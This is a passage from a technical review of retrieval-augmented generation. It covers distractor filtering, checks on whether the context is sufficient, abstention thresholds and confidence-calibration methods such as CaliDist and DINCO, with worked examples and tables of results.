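| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 32.0 | 53.1 | 39.0 | 17.5 | 32.0 |
| Bamboogle | 47.4 | 62.7 | 55.2 | 26.3 | 47.4 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 59.6 | 66.2 | 52.7 | 65.6 |

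The filter prevented nearly all the harm from random passages, but it also removed much of the benefit of searching. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the top result raised the score by 21 points without the filter and by only 7 with it.

Yoran and colleagues examined cases in which the NLI model gave a low probability but the passage had led Llama to the correct answer. In about half of them, the NLI model was wrong. In at least a third of the rest, the answer was correct but the passage didn't directly entail it, perhaps because Llama had combined the passage with information learned in training.

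The filter also accepts an answer copied from a false passage, such as 1787 for the opera, because the passage does entail it.

Training the model avoided most of the trade-off. Yoran and colleagues trained Llama on 414 to 1,000 questions per dataset, with a mixture of good, low-ranked and random passages. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the trained model scored 66.9 with the top result and 41.6 with a random passage. The second score is close to the 42.2 of a version trained and tested without passages. Such training requires access to the model's weights, and the study measured the quality of the answers but not the model's confidence in them.

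### The cost of losing useful passages

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search returns a useful passage for 60 of 100 questions and a distractor for the other 40. The model answers 80 percent of questions correctly with a useful passage, 40 percent from memory alone and 20 percent with a distractor, so it gets 56 right. A filter then removes 36 of the 40 distractors and 18 of the 60 useful passages.

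| Passage | Questions | Accuracy (%) | Expected correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, kept | 42 | 80 | 33.6 |
| Useful, removed | 18 | 40 | 7.2 |
| Distractor, removed | 36 | 40 | 14.4 |
| Distractor, kept | 4 | 20 | 0.8 |

The total is still 56, even though the filter removed 90 percent of the distractors, because losing a useful passage lowers the total twice as much as removing a distractor raises it. If the filter had lost only 6 useful passages, the model would have answered about 61 questions correctly. If a better search engine found useful passages for 80 questions, filtering at the original rates would lower the number of correct answers from 68 to 62.

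Some newer filters strongly favor keeping text. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) prompts its filter model to keep a document when in doubt, and to remove only documents about a different entity or an unrelated topic. For a question about Terry Richardson's age, the filter keeps a page about him that lacks his birthdate and removes one about Tony Richardson. This preserves partial evidence, but it also keeps many related distractors, which generally do more damage than irrelevant text.

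*SKILL-RAG* (2025) uses the answering model's own knowledge to decide which passages are unhelpful. *ReFilter* (2026) filters evidence token by token instead of dropping whole passages.

### Choosing the loss in advance

Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*, let the developer choose what share of the useful text to keep. Their filter uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a cut-off from labelled examples:

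1. Collect snippets of text that are useful for answering known questions, and score how similar each one is to its question.
2. Choose a target, such as keeping 90 percent of useful snippets, and find the score that this share of the examples reaches. With 99 examples, this is the 90th-highest score.
3. For new questions, drop every snippet that scores below the cut-off.

The guarantee holds only if the new questions and snippets resemble the labelled ones. It applies to useful snippets on average, so a question can still lose its only gold passage. It also doesn't cover how many distractors the filter will remove.

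On NeuCLIR, a collection for testing search systems, the unfiltered system scored 0.69 for factual quality. With a target of 95 percent, filtering removed 22 percent of the text and raised the score only slightly, to 0.72. With a target of 80 percent, it removed 53 percent of the text, and the score of 0.68 was not significantly different from the unfiltered score.

The comparison with ordinary filters is less convincing. One fixed similarity cut-off removed 35 percent of the text and kept 76 percent of the useful snippets. The conformal filter also removed 35 percent of the text when its target was to keep 90 percent of the useful snippets, and it met that target. But this version of the conformal filter is also a fixed similarity cut-off, so with the same scores and snippets the two should have kept about the same share. One possible reason for the difference is that the 76 percent is an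 average over questions rather than over snippets. Conformal prediction helps a developer choose the cut-off, but it doesn't make the similarity score better at distinguishing evidence from distractors.

A similar filter failed badly when the search was poor. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, tested it on 13 question sets with Llama 3 8B, a keyword search and a target of 90 percent. Another model judged whether the answers were consistent. Filtering raised the share judged consistent from 53.0 to 59.5 percent on one set of expert questions but lowered it from 65.3 to 49.7 percent on a set about financial reports.

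The filter removed every passage for 39 percent of the financial questions. The search had often failed to find the right text, and its scores did little to distinguish useful passages from the rest. Geissler and colleagues suggest measuring how often at least one passage survives the filter. If that share is far below the target, the guarantee probably doesn't hold.

### Enough information to answer

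Passages can all be relevant without containing the answer. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) describe a study they did at Google with Hailey Joren and other colleagues. They call the retrieved text as a whole the context, which is sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer and insufficient if that information is missing, incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

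In their example, the question is which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A text that names CERN is sufficient, while one that explains how mistyped addresses cause the error is very relevant but insufficient. The definition doesn't require the text to be true, so a text that named the wrong laboratory would also be sufficient.

To label many examples, the researchers built an automatic rater, a language model that reads a question and its context and returns "true" or "false". Human experts labelled 115 examples for comparison. The best version, Gemini 1.5 Pro with an improved prompt, matched their labels at least 93 percent of the time. The rater doesn't need the correct answer as input, so a deployed system can use it before answering.

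Large models usually answered well when the context was sufficient, but when it wasn't, they often gave wrong answers instead of declining. Smaller models often answered wrongly or declined needlessly even when the context was sufficient. Adding retrieved text made the large models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of declining fell from 84 percent without context to 52 percent with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100 to 19 percent. Some of that change is desirable, because the retrieved text often contained the answer.

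According to Rashtchian and Juan, Gemma, a smaller Google model, answered 10.2 percent of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1 percent wrongly with insufficient context. The first figure is low probably because Gemma declined most questions, since a model of its size is unlikely to know almost 90 percent of the answers. The added text may not account for the whole increase, because questions for which a search fails to find enough information are probably harder than average. A fair comparison would use the same questions in both conditions.

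Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen-2.5-7B started with very different refusal rates, which may be why these results seem to conflict with the finding that ten unhelpful passages made Qwen refuse far more often. Without passages, Gemini declined every question, so its refusal rate could only fall, while Qwen refused fewer than 3 percent and had little room to refuse less.

Declining whenever the context is insufficient would also discard many correct answers. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, the large models answered at least 35 percent of questions correctly despite insufficient context. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training or guessed a yes-or-no question correctly. In other cases, the text supplied a fact the model lacked, and the model had learned the rest in training.

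A yes-or-no label is also too simple for some questions. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tests models on questions that the text only partly covers, so a good response answers the covered parts and declines the rest.

### Combining sufficiency with confidence

Selective answering means answering only the questions a system is likely to get right. Two measures describe the result:

Coverage = answers given / questions asked

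Selective accuracy = correct answers / answers given

A system can usually raise its selective accuracy by answering fewer questions, so a fair comparison holds coverage constant.

The Google researchers combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence using logistic regression, a simple formula that turns several inputs into a probability. If c is the confidence and s is 1 for sufficient context and 0 otherwise, the formula is:

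P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = b₀ + b₁c + b₂s

The three b values were fitted to past answers, and the system declined a question if P(wrong) was above a chosen threshold. For closed models, the confidence was the probability the model stated for its answer. For open models, it came from sampling 20 answers and repeatedly asking the model whether they were correct.

Combining confidence with the sufficiency label raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2 to 10 percent for Gemini, GPT and Gemma, compared with using confidence alone. If those are percentage points, a system that answers 70 of 100 questions would get roughly one to seven more of them right. The gain was above 10 percent for Gemma on HotpotQA at low coverage, but zero on MuSiQue, where the fitted formula gave the sufficiency label no weight.

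The comparison used equal coverage, so the gain didn't come from declining more questions. The sufficiency label must therefore have contained information about likely errors that the model's own confidence lacked. The method only changes which answers the user sees and doesn't correct any of them.

Training models to say "I don't know" worked less well. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 2,000 MuSiQue questions, replacing the correct answer with "I don't know" for 400 questions that had insufficient context. On new questions, refusals fell from 53.6 to 38.8 percent and wrong answers rose from 26.8 to 36.2 percent. Training on correct answers alone reduced refusals even more, so the 400 "I don't know" examples only partly offset that effect.

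### Comparing uncertainty with and without passages

A sufficiency rater judges the text but doesn't measure what the model already knows. Zhou, Huang and colleagues estimate both from the model's uncertainty. They sample answers without passages and with them, giving uncertainties U₀ and U₁, and calculate the difference:

ΔU = U₁ − U₀

Their two-stage method first uses U₀ and ΔU to infer what the model knows, then decides whether to refuse:

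1. If U₀ is low, the model probably knows the answer and can answer from memory.
2. If U₀ is high but uncertainty falls sharply with the passages, the passages have probably supplied an answer, and the model can use them.
3. If neither source seems to provide the answer, the system applies a further uncertainty threshold and abstains if the uncertainty is too high.

The thresholds were chosen on a separate set of questions. In the test, each question came with ten passages that didn't contain the answer. The table gives over-refusal, the percentage of questions a model should have been able to answer but refused. The single-threshold method abstains whenever uncertainty is too high, without first inferring what the model knows.

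| Model | No threshold | Single threshold | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.5 | 77.0 | 28.2 |
| Trained with unhelpful passages | 27.0 | 46.2 | 17.6 |
| Trained with gold passages | 0.0 | 24.3 | 10.6 |

Compared with the original model and no threshold, the two-stage method reduced over-refusal by only about 7 points. The drop from 77.0 to 28.2 percent is larger because the single threshold had caused much of the over-refusal. For the model trained with gold passages, the two-stage method introduced refusals where there had been none.

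A model that never refuses will answer questions it should decline, so over-refusal has to be weighed against this opposite error. Correct answers and proper refusals together made up 29.0 percent of the original model's responses, rising to 43.7 percent with the single threshold and 52.3 percent with two stages. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that the rate of needless refusals also varies widely between models, so a developer probably has to choose the thresholds separately for each model.

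The test was easier than real use because none of its passages contained the answer, so relying on them was never the right choice. In a real system, uncertainty could fall sharply because of either a gold passage or a false one. If the model can already give the opera's date without the false page, the first step protects it from that page. Otherwise, the page may make all the model's answers agree on 1787, and the method would treat that agreement as new knowledge.

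### When a false passage gets through

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* tested what happens when a persuasive distractor reaches the model. The study replaced the correct answer in gold passages with a plausible false one. For example, it changed the singer Tami Lynn's name to Anne Archer and left the rest of the passage unchanged. Each false passage appeared with four others that didn't contain the answer, so the right response was to abstain.

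Three small models were told to abstain if the context didn't contain enough information. When the evidence was missing, they abstained on at least 99 percent of questions. When given the false passage, they answered 41.6 percent of questions on average, because the context appeared to contain enough information. Asking them to consider first whether the context was sufficient helped only slightly.

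The study also tested two checks that compare the passages with the model's memory. The conflict check abstains if the model gives a different answer without passages. The entailment check uses an NLI model to look for any passage that contradicts the model's answer from memory. Both checks apply only when the model is fairly confident in its answer from memory.

| Method | Answered with a false passage (%) | Refused a question it could answer (%) |
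|---|---|---|
| No advice about abstaining | 58.2 | 0.2 |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6 | 0.0 |
| Instruction and step-by-step reasoning | 37.8 | 5.3 |
| Conflict check | 13.3 | 49.8 |
| Entailment check | 14.0 | 31.0 |

The last column covers only questions that had gold passages and that the model answered correctly under the instruction to abstain, so the second row is zero by definition. The conflict check prevented most answers based on false passages, but it also prevented answers to half of the questions that the model could answer correctly.

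Most of the needless refusals happened because the models remembered answers incorrectly. When the study replaced Llama's remembered answer with the correct one in the entailment check, needless refusals on Natural Questions fell from 30.5 to 1.1 percent. A deployed system doesn't have the correct answer, but this result suggests that comparing passages with an independent source would work better than comparing them with the model's memory. The entailment check also fails when the model remembers the same wrong answer that the false passage gives, because the two don't contradict each other.

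### What happens to calibration

Declining to answer can improve a calibration score without making the model's confidence any more accurate. With gold passages, the conflict check reduced ECE from 0.416 to 0.141, but the system answered only a third of the questions. Whenever it found a conflict, it declined to answer and recorded zero confidence. The study counted these refusals as wrong, so their zero confidence was almost perfectly calibrated. Confidence in the remaining answers did not change. Across all conditions, confidence became slightly worse at ranking good responses above bad ones.

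Removing distractors can do more, because the model then answers from different text. Liu and colleagues' results with the gold passage alone show what a perfect filter could achieve when the search has found the evidence, though they didn't test a filter. The table compares those results with the results for three passages from a real search, using two small models and their stated confidence percentages.

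| Passages | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC | DeepSeek ECE | DeepSeek AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Contriever search | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Gold passage alone | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.65 |

When the models were given only the gold passage, their stated confidence was much closer to their accuracy. Much of that improvement probably came from more correct answers, and some from evidence that the real searches had missed, which no filter can add. Llama's confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than before, but DeepSeek's did not. Even with a perfect filter, DeepSeek's stated confidence would therefore give users little help in finding the remaining errors.

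None of the filter studies described here measured confidence on the same questions before and after filtering, so there is no direct evidence that a real filter restores calibration. A filter would most likely reduce errors overall but leave the model just as overconfident whenever a persuasive distractor gets through. It can also make calibration worse by removing the gold passage and keeping a false one. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, Llama was much worse calibrated when all the passages were misleading than when one was a gold passage.

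## Correcting confidence scores for noisy context

If a misleading passage gets past the filter, a system can keep the model's answer and lower the answer's confidence score. This can't raise accuracy, but it could warn a user about wrong answers.

The simplest correction multiplies every confidence score by the same number. If a model gives every answer 90 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time, multiplying by two-thirds makes it calibrated. Temperature scaling, a standard method, divides the model's logits by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change how the answers rank, so AUROC stays the same. A better correction needs information about each question that the original score lacks.

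### CaliDist

Jawad and Caragea get that information by trying to mislead the model on purpose. Their method, CaliDist, is mainly for questions with a fixed list of options:

1. Ask the question normally, and record the answer and its confidence p.
2. For each option the model didn't choose, add a distractor that supports it and ask again.
3. Calculate μ, which is high if the distractors often change the answer to a confident new one, and δ, the gap between p and the average confidence with distractors.
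4. Combine these into a reliability score λ, rescaled to run from 0 to 10.
5. Multiply p by a factor between 0 and 1 that rises with λ.

The two formulas are:

λ = (1 − μ) / (δ + ε), before rescaling

Corrected confidence = p × 1 / (1 + e^(−β(λ − α)))

The constant ε is 10⁻¹⁰ and only prevents division by zero. Jawad and Caragea choose α and β by minimizing the Brier score on 200 labelled questions, separately for each model, dataset and style of distractor.

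Of the three styles, one asserts a wrong answer ("My teacher tells me the answer is..."), one asks whether the answer could be a different option, and one edits the question itself.

In an invented example, a model chooses A from three options with confidence 0.9. It switches to B with confidence 0.8 when given a distractor supporting B, and keeps A with confidence 0.6 when given one supporting C. Then μ is 0.8 / 2 = 0.4. The average confidence with distractors is 0.7, so δ is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 and λ is (1 − 0.4) / 0.2 = 3. With α at 2, β at 1 and no rescaling, the factor is 0.73 and the corrected confidence is 0.66. If the model had kept A both times with an average confidence of 0.85, λ would be 20 and the confidence would stay at 0.9.

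The formula fails when a model changes its answer without changing its confidence. If both distractors had produced new answers with confidence 0.9, μ would be 0.9 but δ would be zero. λ would then be 0.1 divided by 10⁻¹⁰, or one billion, and the corrected confidence would still be 0.9, even though the model was misled both times. Rescaling the scores doesn't fix this, because it keeps them in the same order.

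Jawad and Caragea tested CaliDist on 1,000 questions from each of seven datasets. The tasks include judging whether one sentence follows from another, recognizing paraphrases, answering common-sense questions and solving algebra problems. The table gives average ECE when confidence is based on token probabilities and the distractors assert a wrong answer. The last two rows cover only three of the datasets.

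| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | CaliDist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | – | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.18 | – | 0.04 |

These are large gains, but a much simpler correction could probably have achieved most of them. On questions about sentences from scientific papers, Qwen3's ECE and Brier score were both 0.386. A model gets those scores if it is wrong 38.6 percent of the time and fully confident in every answer. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.614 would have reduced ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.237. CaliDist's Brier score was only slightly better, between 0.226 and 0.234 depending on the style of distractor.

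Temperature scaling should have done better against CaliDist on Qwen3 and Gemma, because a high enough temperature can remove that much overconfidence. The fitted temperatures were probably too low. On Llama, where temperature scaling worked, its average Brier score was 0.182, compared with 0.180 for CaliDist.

CaliDist improved the ranking of answers by confidence, which multiplying the confidence scores by a constant can't do. On the four datasets with published AUROC scores for Qwen3, AUROC rose by 4 to 10 points. Four models were also much more accurate on questions where distractors rarely changed their answers. A model's reaction to distractors therefore helps predict whether its original answer was right.

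The gains mostly disappeared for the closed models when CaliDist corrected the confidence percentages they stated in words. GPT-4o mini's average ECE was 0.119 before correction and between 0.109 and 0.122 after, and Gemini's results were similar. This limitation is serious because many leading closed models don't return token probabilities.

All of these scores come from questions without planted distractors. CaliDist adds distractors only to calculate the correction, so the tests don't show whether it works when the original prompt already contains one. It could easily fail there. If a passage has led a model to answer that *The Magic Flute* premiered in 1787, the model may give the same answer with the same confidence after CaliDist suggests 1791, and CaliDist would then treat the wrong answer as reliable.

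### Rival answers that the model writes

*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) uses "distractor" to mean a rival answer that the model writes itself, rather than text added to the question. The model rates its own answer and each rival in separate prompts, and the method checks whether the ratings are consistent.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin give the example of a model that can't identify Kang Ji-hwan. It might give 60 percent confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate prompt, 60 percent to the claim that he was born in 1990. The two claims can't both be true, so the confidence scores shouldn't add up to 120 percent. They use the term suggestibility for a model's tendency to become more confident in a claim simply because it is in the prompt. Each claim must be tested in its own prompt, because a model that is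 given all the rival claims together can make its percentages add up to 100 by arithmetic.

Their method, DINCO, divides the model's confidence in its answer by the total. If c₀ is the rating of the model's answer and cⱼ is the rating of rival j, the formula is:

Normalized confidence = c₀ / max(1, c₀ + Σ wⱼcⱼ)

A natural language inference model gives each rival answer a weight wⱼ, which is low if the rival repeats another rival or doesn't contradict the model's answer. If two contradictory birth years each have a confidence of 0.6, the total is 1.2 and the normalized confidence is 0.5. If the total is below 1, the confidence doesn't change. DINCO then averages the result with the share of sampled answers that agree with the model's answer.

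To check the idea, Wang and Stengel-Eskin had Qwen3-8B rate ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. The ratings added up to more on average for questions the model got wrong, but the total was also above 1 for many it got right. The table compares the full method with simpler ones. The model's own rating is the probability it gives to "yes" when asked whether its answer is correct.

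| Confidence signal | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA: ECE | AUROC | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own rating | 0.240 | 0.817 | 0.547 | 0.644 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.220 | 0.750 |
| Normalized rating | 0.171 | 0.853 | 0.164 | 0.729 |
| DINCO | 0.097 | 0.879 | 0.089 | 0.786 |
| DINCO, text output only | – | – | 0.161 | 0.605 |

DINCO used five rivals and five samples. For Qwen3-8B, it used 32 percent more computation than taking ten samples, but it was better calibrated than even 100 samples. For GPT-4.1 without token probabilities (last row), DINCO still had a lower ECE than sampling, but its confidence scores were much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

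The experiments gave the models no retrieved passages, and it isn't obvious how the method should handle them. If the false passage about the opera stays in the prompt while the model rates the possible dates, the model might rate 1787 at 0.95 and 1791 at 0.05. These ratings add up to 1, so normalization would change nothing. If the system removed the passage before asking for ratings, the model might rate 1787 at 0.6 and 1791 at 0.9. Dividing by the total of 1.5 would then reduce confidence in 1787 to 0.4. But removing passages would also lower confidence in correct answers that the model learned from them.

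### Hidden states and retrieval uncertainty

A model may contain signs of an error that its output doesn't show. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Zhou, Medina and Chawla trained small logistic regression models, called probes, to predict from these numbers whether an answer was correct. They used 70 percent of the labelled answers for training and the rest for testing.

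One probe reads the hidden state of the last token in the answer. Another averages the hidden states of several tokens, such as the most or least uncertain ones. The table gives AUROC, averaged over Fanar1-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B.

| Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Model's judgement of its own answer | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
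| Uncertainty calculated from logits | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Probe on averaged tokens | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The probes were far better on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and moderately better on math. On TriviaQA they were barely better than the average log-probability, which needs no training. Zhou, Medina and Chawla recommend averaging over tokens, but they tried several sets of tokens and reported the best result. The simpler probe on the last token did equally well without that advantage.

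The study's abstract links the probes to the overconfidence caused by misleading passages, but the AUROC scores come from questions without passages. A probe might detect when a model lacks knowledge and still miss an answer copied from a false source. The study also doesn't report ECE for the probes, so their probabilities might rank answers well but be too high or too low. Probes require access to the model's internal values, so they can't be used on closed models.

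*MIRAGE* (2026) adds an estimate of how strongly noisy retrieved text affects the model. The estimate uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A Bayesian calibrator then combines this retrieval uncertainty with the model's original uncertainty, so the same original score can be corrected differently depending on the passages. The abstract reports better calibration on general, financial, biomedical and film questions but gives no figures, so it's hard to judge whether the extra step is worthwhile.

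### Training the model instead

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned four small models, which can change a model's answers as well as its confidence. Each model first wrote 16 responses to each of 6,000 questions, with three passages per question. The researchers kept responses in which the model judged the passages correctly and followed the NOVA rules for noisy context, then chose the response to each question whose confidence best matched its correctness. After they balanced the types of passage, 1,945 training examples remained per model. Compared with plain prompting, training lowered average ECE by 10.9 points, from 0.405 to 0.296, and raised AUROC by about 7 points. With five passages in the prompt instead of three, it lowered ECE by 8.0 points. Training on the same answers and confidence percentages without the reasoning left average ECE at 0.406, so learning to assess the passages seems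 to have been essential.

Other training methods aim only at accuracy. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned models with hard distractors and raised accuracy by up to 7.5 percent compared with training on ordinary retrieved passages. *Lost in the Noise* used reinforcement learning, with the usual reward for a correct answer and a "rationale-aware" reward for identifying the useful information in the model's reasoning. With hard negatives, the ordinary average score of Qwen3-4B rose from 34.4 to 40.8 with the usual reward alone and to 42.9 with both. The additional reward also added 2 to 3 points in the two other models. Neither study reports whether the trained models were better calibrated, and training could make a model more confident in its remaining errors.

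Training a model to refuse has a similar limitation. Zhou, Huang and colleagues found that training that improved refusal didn't necessarily improve calibration. This makes sense because refusing is a yes-or-no decision, while calibration depends on the confidence of every answer. For example, a model could refuse 40 questions it would have got wrong and answer the other 60 with 95 percent confidence. If 45 of those answers are correct, the model refuses well but is overconfident by 20 points.

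### Tests on unseen distractors

A deployed system will receive distractors that its developers didn't anticipate. The best test would leave one kind of distractor, such as false passages, out of the training data and then measure calibration on that kind, but the published tests don't do this.

| Method | Distractors in the scored questions | Closest test of new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| CaliDist | None | Settings from one task applied to a harder one |
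| DINCO | None | Biomedical questions |
| Hidden-state probes | None | None |
| *MIRAGE* | Noisy retrieved text | Several subject areas |
| NOVA fine-tuning | Irrelevant, related and misleading passages | Passages from real searches |
| Rationale-aware reward | Random documents, random chats and hard negatives | The same kinds from different sources, for accuracy only |

CaliDist's settings improved calibration on the harder tasks, which suggests that a developer may not need new labelled examples for every task. But this is little evidence of how CaliDist would handle new distractors, since the scored questions had none. Liu and colleagues call the five-passage test of NOVA out-of-distribution, but it used the same three kinds of noise as the training data, so it doesn't show how NOVA handles new kinds either.

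Their test with real searches is more informative, because the training passages were synthetic. Fine-tuning reduced average ECE from 0.49 to 0.30 with passages from the Contriever search system, and from 0.46 to 0.32 with keyword search. The training carried over to real passages, but the models' stated confidence was still off by about 30 percentage points on average. Liu and colleagues don't break these results down by kind of passage, so the remaining errors could come mainly from false pages, related pages without the answer, or searches that found nothing useful.
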